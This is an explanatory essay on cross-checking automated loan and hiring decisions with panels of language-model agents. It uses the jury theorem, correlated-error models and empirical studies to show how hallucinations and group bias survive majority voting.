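# Using several language-model agents to cross-check automated decisions for hallucination and bias

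## What it means for several models to check one decision

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or respond to text. An organisation can give such a model a case file and have it recommend a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, shortlist a job applicant, pay a claim or refer a patient. The model's mistakes are written as fluently as its correct work, so a busy clerk will often miss them. One proposed remedy is to have other models examine the case before the decision takes effect.

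An agent is one of these models together with its instructions and the software that feeds it documents and uses its output. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for systems that observe their environment and act in it with little human help, so a program that contains a language model may not qualify. Many of the checkers in research on lending and hiring would not, since they read one file and return one answer. A panel is two or more agents, in the broader sense, whose outputs on the same case somebody combines or compares.

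One model playing several roles is not a panel. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) included such a condition in *AgentFairBench*, a test of whether agents treat groups differently. Within a single request, the model plays an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, then reaches a consensus. They had called this a two-agent pipeline in an earlier draft but withdrew the description.

### A loan file with two faults

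A mortgage lender, for example, might use a model to read an application form and sixty days of bank statements, recommend approval or refusal, and write its reasons. Three other models then check the recommendation. If they cannot settle the case, it goes to a human loan officer, which is called escalation.

Lending firms have begun using agents to work on application files, according to *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested seven models on questions that users had asked a working loan assistant, such as which deposits count as large. The best model scored 80.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed items and wrongly included ones.

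Suppose the lender's model recommends approving an applicant, Claire Hughes, and writes that her 2025 tax return confirms an income of $92,000, but the file contains no tax return. This is a hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or that the documents in the case do not support. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors of factuality, which contradict facts about the world, from errors of faithfulness, which depart from what the user supplied. The claim about the tax return is an error of faithfulness, so it is a hallucination even if Hughes does earn $92,000.

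In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave real mortgage applications to four small open models, which could pick reasons for refusal from a standard list of nine. The applications held no credit information, yet a finance-tuned model cited credit history in roughly half of its refusals for some groups of files. That figure should be near zero, especially since the list also included "incomplete application".

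The other fault appears when somebody at the lender resubmits the Hughes file with only the name changed, to Fatima Hassan, and the model recommends refusal. If that keeps happening to one group, the lender has a group disparity, a systematic difference in decisions or error rates between groups. Swapping the name is the standard test. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces it to a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés with equal qualifications and racially suggestive names, and found that callback rates differed substantially by name.

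### Why models invent facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has not seen a given date often enough cannot tell the right one from the 364 wrong ones. Producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, and by their calculation a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of misjudging whether statements are valid. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage,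 even if every sentence it learned from was true.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers compete on discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues compare this guessing to a student bluffing in an exam. They do not think hallucination is inevitable, since a program that looks answers up in a fixed database and otherwise declines to answer never hallucinates.

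This only partly fits the missing tax return. The birthday argument concerns facts that a model must recall, whereas the tax return is a question about papers the model has been given. The argument about guessing applies better. Toles and colleagues found that all seven models they tested wrongly included transactions far more often than they left out correct ones, and suggest that one cause is a tendency to guess rather than give up. It probably also matters that mortgage approvals usually mention a tax return, so a model is likely to write that sentence whether or not the document exists.

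### Why one biased answer looks like any other

Fatima Hassan's application is refused, with a stated reason such as high debts for her income. Claire Hughes's application, identical except for the name, is approved. Each decision looks ordinary on its own, and only comparing them reveals that the name made a difference.

A single pair of applications with different outcomes does not establish a group disparity. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a test with 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except for a typically White or typically Black name. The decision differed in 22 pairs, with the model approving only the White name in 12 and only the Black name in 10. The overall approval rates were 27.27% for White names and 27.13% for Black names. Someone who saw only one of those 22 pairs might have concluded that the model favored whichever group it approved in that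 pair.

Scores are also noisy, since many models score the same file differently on different runs. Morla and colleagues gave each file six names and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score. Even when names have no effect, the gap across six runs is about 2.25 times the gap between two, because six scores spread more widely than two. In their first draft, they missed this and interpreted a ratio of 2.4 as substantial disparity. After they corrected for it and ran every file repeatedly, no group effect remained in lending, but four small ones remained in hiring, of 1.4 to 2.7 points on a hundred-point scale. In all four, the names suggesting white men scored lowest.

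A lender should test the Hughes file for a gap caused by the name alone, but may well not find one. Other cues can have a larger effect. Agarwal and colleagues left out the name and changed the neighbourhood, including its stated minority share. Three of their four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications with a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, compared with 34.0% of the same applications with a White neighbourhood.

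Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the two models for which Morla and colleagues found nothing in lending. The studies don't really conflict, because Agarwal and colleagues used 8,373 pairs and an explicit percentage, while Morla and colleagues used twelve invented files and a name. The files in the larger study were also thin, with no credit score, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that this may have made the models rely more on the other information. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) gives that concern some support. In one comparison, the recommended interest rate changed with the applicant's stated race in 51% of cases when the model had little other information, and in 23% when it had a fuller profile.

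### What each agent sees

Panels differ most in what their members get to read.

The simplest arrangement gives all four models the Hughes file and keeps their answers separate. Software then compares the answers, usually by majority vote. *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Multiple-Large Language Model (Multi-LLM)* (2025) describes the purpose of such an ensemble as cancelling out independent errors, with little or no communication between the models. The three checkers never read the sentence about the tax return, so none of them checks the file for the return. They may still expose the problem indirectly if they find no confirmation of the income and recommend refusal.

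A reviewer is an agent that checks another agent's decision or the reasons given for it. It receives the file, the recommendation and the reasons. It can search for the tax return and report that there is none, which is the most direct way to catch this fault. But it reads a confident argument for approval before forming its own view. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which every model reads all the earlier answers and the last one decides. A model correcting its own draft is a special case of that chain.

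In a debate, the agents see one another's answers and may change their own. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) has two agents decide privately, exchange comments and decide again. If they still differ, another model acts as judge. If they agree, their answer stands, "regardless of its correctness". Du and colleagues also tried a committee, where a coordinating model collects the others' answers, drafts a proposal and seeks their approval, with a threshold of 50%. After agents have exchanged answers, four of them may give the same answer because three adopted the fourth's.

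None of these arrangements can show whether the name on a file affects the decision, because every agent reads the same file with the same name. To test this, someone has to submit a second copy with a different name. Without that step, the panel can reduce a disparity only by accident, when its agents happen to be biased in different directions.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications. Under its own rules, 60 deserve approval and 40 deserve refusal. The lender's model, working alone, approves 54 of the 60 and 8 of the 40. The 8 wrong approvals are false acceptances, and the 6 wrong refusals are false rejections. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. Here, 54 correct approvals and 32 correct refusals out of 100 decisions give an accuracy of 86%.

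The lender now adds three reviewers, and an approval stands only if all three endorse it. Suppose they block 6 of the 8 bad approvals and 5 of the 54 good ones.

| | Model alone | With three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances (of 40) | 8 | 2 |
| False rejections (of 60) | 6 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 87% |

Accuracy has barely changed, but the lender makes six fewer bad loans and turns away five more qualified applicants. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and to whom.

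Accuracy also doesn't measure either fault in the Hughes file. If Hughes qualifies, her approval counts as correct even though the tax return was invented. And if the 60 good applicants are 30 men and 30 women, the 11 false rejections could fall on 2 men and 9 women without changing any figure in the table, so group disparity needs its own measures. Reasons matter separately from outcomes because applicants act on them. US lending rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and an applicant who is told the reason was their credit history, when nobody looked at it, will try to fix the wrong thing.

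### The case for a panel

Supporters of cross-checking argue that a model is poor at checking its own output, and that a second model can help because it did not write the draft. The system described in *EdgeJury* (2026) sends each draft to different models with different roles for one round of criticism, because a model may fail to notice its own errors. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* warns of confirmation bias when a model reflects on its own output. Du and colleagues argue that a model asked to remove prejudice from an answer often misses it, and may even justify the answer with the stereotype that produced it.

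Supporters also expect different training to produce different mistakes, and the audit by Agarwal and colleagues gives this some support. Of the four models audited, Llama 3.1 8B had the widest gap in refusals but hardly any gap in its use of the vague reason "Other". Mistral 7B refused both versions of an application at almost the same rate, but gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 7.7% for the matched White ones. A panel with both models would have one member relatively free of each fault. Still, three of the four models leaned the same way on the decision itself, so a majority vote would probably have kept much of that lean.

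Disagreement between models can show that something is wrong, even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. In a later version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. Each confidently gave a different wrong answer.

They also tried a crude version of the warning within a single model, which generated two answers and abstained if they did not match. On 4,326 factual questions, their scores imply that this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. Correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. For a lender, the lost answers would be good applications waiting for a loan officer's review, which is acceptable if the queue is short.

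### Separate calls, different models, independent errors

All of these arguments depend on the checkers failing on different cases, but it is easy to assemble a panel whose members fail on the same ones.

Separate calls mean only that the software sent the file more than once, so the answers may share errors. Toles and colleagues asked models each question twice, with different documents each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the second version wrong 7.1% of the time when it had got the first right, and 76.0% of the time when it had got the first wrong. The other six models were 3.0 to 6.8 times more likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong than after getting it right. This is partly because some questions are harder than others, but knowing that doesn't help a panel catch the errors. If a model makes a mistake, asking it three times would mostly return the same mistake.

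Models from different vendors can still make the same errors. Their errors are independent only if knowing that one model is wrong on a case does not make it more likely that another is wrong on it. The jury theorem, the classical argument for majority voting, assumes this independence. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-member panel of its five best judging models. The best panel was barely more accurate than the best single model (89.61% against 89.55%) because the strongest judges shared most of their errors.

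Toles and colleagues inserted a deposit into a bank statement, varied only the sender's name, and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. Each model came from a different developer in the United States, China or France. Five of the models flagged all ten Arabic names, so a majority vote would have flagged all ten too. The same vote would have flagged at most two of the ten English names.

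## Why independent votes help and shared errors limit them

The jury theorem is correct, but the models that flagged the Arabic names did not meet its assumption of independent errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, published the result in 1785. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, sets out its assumptions. Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and nobody abstains. Each voter has the same probability, p, of being right, and p is above one half. They vote independently of one another and of outside influence, and the majority wins. Under these assumptions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, as long as the number stays odd to avoid ties, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows.

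For a panel of k voters, the probability of a correct majority is

$$P_{\text{maj}}=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly j voters are right, and the sum covers every j large enough to be a majority.

If three agents are each right on 80% of loan files and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, which adds 38.4%. The majority is right 89.6% of the time, which cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. With five such agents the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with seven, 96.7%. Voting helps because an agent that misreads a file usually does so alone, and the others outvote it.

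Accuracy rises much more slowly as agents are added when each one is barely better than a coin toss. A majority vote of three agents with 55% accuracy is right only 57.5% of the time. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses a standard bound to estimate that about 1,400 such agents would be enough for 99.9% accuracy.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no voting rule produces fewer errors than a simple majority when the voters are independent and equally accurate and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

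### When the majority is usually wrong

The theorem also implies that adding agents makes the majority less accurate when each agent is right less than half the time. If each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 35.2% of the time with three agents and 31.7% with five, and its accuracy falls towards zero as the panel grows.

A lender could use a model that is right on 80% of files without knowing that it is wrong on most of the difficult ones. Suppose each agent is right on 95% of ordinary files, which make up three quarters of the total, and on only 35% of the rest, perhaps applications from self-employed people with irregular deposits. Each agent's overall accuracy is then 80%. Suppose also that the agents' errors are independent within each kind of file.

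| Agents voting | Ordinary files | Difficult files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 28.2% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 23.5% | 80.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 75% |

A lender who put the 80% average into Condorcet's formula would expect 89.6% accuracy from three agents but would get 81.5%. Five agents would be slightly less accurate than three. A very large panel would be less accurate than a single agent and would get every self-employed applicant wrong.

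The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version of the theorem that allows for such variation. It requires the voters' accuracy to be above one half by any amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. Larger groups are then more reliable, but their reliability levels off below certainty if some cases mislead most voters. The lender's panel fails even this weaker condition, because the agents' accuracy is 15 points below one half on a quarter of the files and never 15 points above it.

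### Why separate votes go wrong together

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes can be dependent even when the voters never communicate, because they can still respond to the same causes. Suppose an applicant edits a bank statement to show a higher salary. Three agents read the file in separate calls, without seeing one another's work, and all approve it. The file misled all three and would probably mislead a fourth, because adding votes does not correct misleading evidence that every voter shares.

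Models also share causes that jurors do not, such as overlapping training text.

Among files where the shared cause is the same, such as those with a forged statement, the agents' remaining errors may well be independent, as the theorem requires. But the agents are mostly wrong on those files, so voting makes the decisions worse. The encyclopedia describes this as a general tension. As more of the shared causes are held fixed, independence becomes more plausible, but it becomes less plausible that the voters are right more often than not.

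The error correlation, r, measures how strongly two agents tend to err on the same files. If each agent errs on 20% of files, both are wrong on 4% when their errors are independent (r = 0), 12% when r = 0.5, and 20% when they always fail together (r = 1). For the lender's mixture of ordinary and difficult files, r is 0.42, even though the errors are independent within each kind of file.

Whether that 0.42 should count as dependence depends on what the figure is used for. A researcher who wants to know if two models have the same blind spots should allow for some items being hard for every model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of models used as judges, does this by simulating judges that vote independently at each level of difficulty and comparing their majority with the real panel's majority. A lender, who only needs to know whether the panel will catch the errors, has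 no reason to make that allowance.

How often agents agree does not show how correlated their errors are. Two independent agents with 80% accuracy give the same yes-or-no answer on 68% of files, mostly because both are right. When many different answers are possible, agents can also disagree even though their errors are correlated. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found this with arithmetic problems, where wrong answers were scattered over many different numbers. The scatter made the panels look diverse but did not make their members any less likely to fail on the same problems.

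### The effective number of votes

One way to estimate how many independent agents would carry as much information as a correlated panel is to measure how much the share of correct votes varies from file to file.

Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of a single vote, a measure of its spread, is p(1−p). With k independent votes, the variance of the share that is correct shrinks to p(1−p)/k, because the agents' separate errors tend to cancel. With correlated votes, every pair also adds a covariance of r × p(1−p), and there are many pairs. The variance of the share becomes

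$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)r\bigr]$$

Setting this equal to the variance for n independent votes, p(1−p)/n, and solving for n gives

$$n=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

A panel of k agents is equivalent to k independent votes when r = 0 and to one vote when r = 1. At r = 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes, and nine are equivalent to 1.8. The effective number of votes, n, never exceeds 1/r, so at this correlation it cannot exceed 2 however many agents are added. At r = 0.1 the limit is ten, and Aksu points out that even a panel of a thousand agents would not exceed it.

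Bertalanič and Fortuna take the formula from survey sampling, where it is called the Kish design effect. A pollster who interviews five people in each household gets fewer independent opinions than interviews. The ceiling would not hold if r fell as the panel grew, but in their experiments, with up to 30 agents, the correlation between agents' correctness did not fall.

The formula describes the spread of the votes, though, and does not by itself determine how often the majority is right.

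### Three agents with a correlation of one half

Calculating a vote's accuracy from the correlation between voters' errors requires a further assumption about how those errors cluster. With three voters, for example, knowing how often each pair fails together is not enough to work out how often all three do.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) models correlated votes with the beta-binomial model. For each file, the model randomly draws one accuracy for all three agents, who then vote independently at that accuracy. The draw comes from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with parameters p(1−r)/r and (1−p)(1−r)/r, where p is the average accuracy and r is the correlation. For p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the parameters are 0.8 and 0.2. Most files then have an accuracy close to 0 or 1, meaning that either nearly every agent would get the file wrong or nearly every agent would get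 it right.

Zhang derives the probability of a correct majority of three:

$$M=\frac{p\,\bigl(p+r(1-p)\bigr)\bigl(3-2p+r(2p-1)\bigr)}{1+r}$$

With the same numbers, this is 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.7 / 1.5, or 81.6%. Adding two agents raises accuracy by 1.6 percentage points over a single agent, compared with 9.6 points if the agents were independent.

| Outcome on a file | Independent | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
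| All three right | 51.2% | 67.2% |
| Two right | 38.4% | 14.4% |
| One right | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| None right | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| **Majority right** | **89.6%** | **81.6%** |

The share of files on which exactly one agent is right happens to be the same in both columns. The entire loss comes from the bottom of the table, where all three agents are wrong and there is no dissenting vote to indicate a possible error.

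Adding more agents to a panel of this kind gains little. Five agents reach 82.1%. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) gives the limit for an unlimited panel, where the majority is right exactly when the accuracy drawn for the case is above one half. For these values that is 83.1% of files, so about 17% stay wrong. The paper also includes a proof that, under this model, an unlimited panel always does better than one agent if p is above one half. In the lender's mixture of files, by contrast, an unlimited panel did worse than one agent.

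Zhang compared the formula with daily calls to buy or sell stocks by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. On 177 occasions when all three made a call, their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes them equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, close to the formula's 60.1%, whereas independent agents would have reached 64.9%. The close match is weak evidence for the formula, because any reasonable formula would predict that near-identical voters do about as well as one. All three also gave "buy" calls almost every time, and agents that give the same answer are necessarily right or wrong together.

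Other patterns of clustering can give quite different results for the same r. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with three advisers that are all right on 50% of cases, split two to one in favour of the right answer on 30%, and all wrong on 20%. Each is right 70% of the time and the correlation is about 0.52, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for independent advisers. This happens because either one adviser is wrong and the other two outvote it, or all three are wrong together.

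A model with an opinion leader shows the same thing for large panels. The leader does not vote, but each agent copies the leader's view with some probability and otherwise judges for itself. Karge shows that if everyone is equally accurate, the correlation between two votes, r, is the square of the copying probability. Suppose the leader and the agents are all 80% accurate and each agent copies half the time, so that r is 0.25. When the leader is wrong, an agent is right only if it ignores the leader and judges correctly, which happens 40% of the time. The majority of a large panel is therefore wrong whenever the leader is, so the panel is 80% accurate, no better than one agent. If the agents copy only 30% of the time, r falls to 0.09 and each agent is right 56% of the time when the leader is wrong. A large panel is then almost always right, although by the formula above it is equivalent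 to only about 11 independent votes.

When every reviewer on a panel reads the same draft, the draft influences them somewhat as an opinion leader would. How much it matters depends on whether it can lower most reviewers' chance of being right to below one half on the files where the draft is wrong.

### What an unlimited panel still gets wrong

Many studies of language models describe shared errors differently, using the one-factor Gaussian model. Every agent has a hidden difficulty score for each file and gets the file wrong if the score exceeds a cutoff. The score has a part common to all agents and a part specific to each, both drawn from bell curves. The latent correlation, ρ, is the share of the score's variance that comes from the common part.

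As the panel grows, the private parts average out and only the common part decides the result. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give the error that remains in an infinitely large majority:

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, which is close to the average correlation that Li and Hai measured between open models from different families. An agent errs when its score exceeds 0.84, which happens 20% of the time. A panel with an unlimited number of agents errs when the common part of the score alone exceeds 0.84. The common part has a standard deviation of √0.6, or about 0.775, so it must be more than 1.09 standard deviations above average, which happens 13.9%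 of the time. Even an unlimited number of agents therefore reduces the error rate only from 20% to about 14%.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that even the best possible rule for combining votes cannot get below this floor when the agents are equally accurate and equally correlated. Any improvement therefore has to come from agents whose errors are less alike.

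The bell curves are assumed for convenience, but they seem to describe real models fairly well. Turkmen and colleagues fitted the bell-curve model to the errors that 12 language models made on medical exam questions, using only the models' accuracies and data on pairs of models. Its predictions of how often any given number of models would fail on the same question closely matched the data. On these questions, the best single model had an error rate of about 17%, and the best panel they assembled, with five models, averaged 16.3%.

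### Two correlations that should not be mixed

The latent correlation ρ measures the correlation between the agents' hidden scores, and r measures the correlation between their observable errors. For agents with 80% accuracy, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an r of only about 0.37. This relationship changes with accuracy, so no single factor converts ρ to r for every panel.

Using ρ in place of the observed correlation, or the reverse, gives wrong answers. If a lender put ρ = 0.6 into the formula for effective votes, it would get a ceiling of 1.7 votes instead of the correct 2.7. If it used an observed correlation of 0.5 as ρ in the Gaussian formula, it would conclude that an unlimited panel would be wrong on 11.7% of files. The correct conversion gives a ρ of about 0.75 and an error rate of 16.5%, close to the 17% that the beta-binomial model gives for the same observed correlation.

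The two correlations are easy to confuse because the same symbol is often used for both. Zhang and Karge use ρ for the correlation of observed votes or errors, while Li and Hai and Turkmen and colleagues use it for the latent one. Aksu uses one letter for both within a single theorem and its proof. The theorem's conclusion still holds because it only requires the correlation to be above zero, but a calculation that mixed up the two would be wrong.

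### What a vote margin is worth

A lender sees the votes and not the truth, so it would help to know how much more a 3–0 vote means than a 2–1 vote. Under independence there is an exact answer. Write q for 1−p, the chance that an agent is wrong. If the majority leads by d votes, it is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^{d}}$$

Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by p/q, and each vote against it divides them by p/q. Opposing votes cancel and only the lead matters, so an 8–5 vote is as strong evidence for the answer as a 3–0 vote.

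For agents with 80% accuracy, p/q is 4. A one-vote lead gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, so a 2–1 decision is no more reliable than a single agent. A 3–0 decision has odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5%. A split vote can be much less reliable than the panel's overall accuracy suggests. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, the majority of 14 advisers, each with 70% accuracy, is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6.

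These figures average over both verdicts. When one verdict is rare, the odds that it is correct must account for how rare it is. If one insurance claim in 100 is fraudulent and three independent agents with 80% accuracy all call a claim fraudulent, the odds that they are right are 64 to 99, a probability of about 39%.

Shared errors reduce the reliability of unanimous verdicts much further. In the beta-binomial example, all three agents agree on 76% of files, compared with 52% under independence. But their unanimous verdict is right only 88.4% of the time, compared with 98.5% under the independent formula. A lender relying on that formula would expect about one mistake in 65 unanimous decisions but get about one in nine.

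The gap widens with larger panels. Sasahara and colleagues simulated their 14 advisers with the one-factor Gaussian model. Independent advisers would all be wrong in about one in 20 million cases. With a latent correlation of 0.2, all 14 were wrong in about one in 2,000 cases, and with 0.5, in about one in 66.

If three agents with 80% accuracy agree on far more than 52% of files, their errors are probably correlated. Sasahara and colleagues caution that easy files or unequal agents can also raise agreement, and that positive correlation doesn't always reduce the number of splits. High agreement is therefore a reason to suspect correlated errors, but confirming them requires files with known answers.

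Li and Hai describe how, past a certain point, further approvals can make it less likely that an application is good. This can happen when the agents' errors are more strongly correlated on bad applications than on good ones, for example because a skilful forgery fools all of them while individual agents may still doubt an honest file. The number of approvals a panel should require therefore depends partly on this pattern of errors, and also on how serious each kind of mistake is.

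### What voting removes and what it keeps

Each agent makes some idiosyncratic errors, which other agents do not share, and some shared ones. If one agent in a panel of three skips a line of a bank statement, the other two outvote it, and adding agents removes more of this idiosyncratic error. Accepting a forged salary is a shared error. Each agent that accepts it adds a vote for the wrong decision, so a larger panel only makes that decision look better supported.

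*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often errors were shared in one real panel. Three classifiers, built on the same model but given different inputs, sorted the speakers at city council meetings. Each classifier made 24% to 30% of its errors alone, and a majority vote of the three corrects all of these. It shared the rest with at least one other classifier, and on a yes-or-no question two wrong votes out of three decide the result. The majority vote was still 87.7% accurate, higher than any of the three alone, so a panel can be useful without full independence.

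Shared errors limit how much a larger panel can help. Aksu proves that as a panel grows without limit, its error rate approaches the proportion of cases on which shared circumstances make each agent more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such cases, correlation between the agents only means that more votes are needed to reach the right answer. If 14% of cases are like this, the panel will still get 14% wrong however many agents are added. Adding agents also won't correct a bias against one group of applicants if most of the agents share it.

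## How far current models make the same mistakes

Researchers have to measure whether a real panel is closer to three independent votes or to one. Software engineers faced the same question about human programmers forty years ago.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming resembles a panel of agents. Several teams write the same program separately, all the programs run on each input, and the majority output is used. The predicted gain in reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

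*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

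Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 inputs, a figure that follows from the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who had never met made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer handled only one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. Supporters of N-version programming sharply disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with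 *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with models as the programmers. Five coding tools running 23 models wrote the missile program in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs came from two different tools.

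### The same wrong answer across 350 models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option.

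When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, on average across pairs. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Almost every pair exceeded the chance rate. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

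They then ran a regression to see which pairs of models agree most. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Their coefficients imply that two Helm models from different developers agree on 60% of their joint errors if both have average accuracy, and on about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. A lender that buys the best model from each of two vendors therefore gets a pair whose mistakes are more alike than those of two average models.

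These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong on the same question, so they are not the error correlation used in the arithmetic of voting. For a decision to approve or refuse, the measure adds nothing, because two agents that are both wrong must have given the same answer. It matters when the panel chooses among several options, such as the nine standard reasons for refusing a mortgage. Disagreement between mistaken agents would expose the error, but on this evidence they often choose the same wrong option.

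### Consequences for grading and hiring

Shared errors distort any test in which one model grades another. Suppose a lender has no verified outcomes for 100 old files, so it uses its best model's decisions as the answer key. That model is right on 80 files. A weaker model is right on 60, including 55 that the first model also got right. Both are wrong on 15 files, and if those files have several possible answers, the models might give the same wrong answer on nine of them. The weaker model then scores 64, four points above its true score. A model more accurate than the judge is scored too low, because it loses a mark each time it is right and the judge is wrong.

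Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In some cases, the overrating was much greater when the judge and the model it rated came from the same company. A lender that uses one vendor's model to grade a panel built on that vendor's models should expect inflated scores.

For a third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and scored a quarter of the combinations by hand. A model's error here is the difference between its score and the human score. They estimated by regression that the errors of two typical models from different companies have a correlation of about 0.65. That estimate is probably too high, because any quirk in the human score affects every model's error. For example, if the human rater was harsh on one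 résumé, all 20 models' scores for it will look too high.

A simulated job market used the same scores. Each firm picks one of the 20 models at random, ranks the applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people by lottery, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With the models, about 20% got none. If all the firms shared one ranking, it would be 75%. Comparing the models with a lottery can overstate the problem, because some résumés suit no firm and competent firms should all reject them. The 20% is therefore not a count of people wrongly shut out, but it does show that applying to another firm does not give an applicant an independent chance. In another version, each firm had one job to fill. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired if firms ranked at random, but only about twice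 as likely if they all used one model.

Shared rankings also helped the applicants every firm wanted, who got more offers and ended up at firms they liked better.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how much correlated errors weaken a voting panel, which Kim and colleagues did not. The nine judges were models from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A reviewer does a similar task when it checks whether a loan file supports a stated reason. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct.

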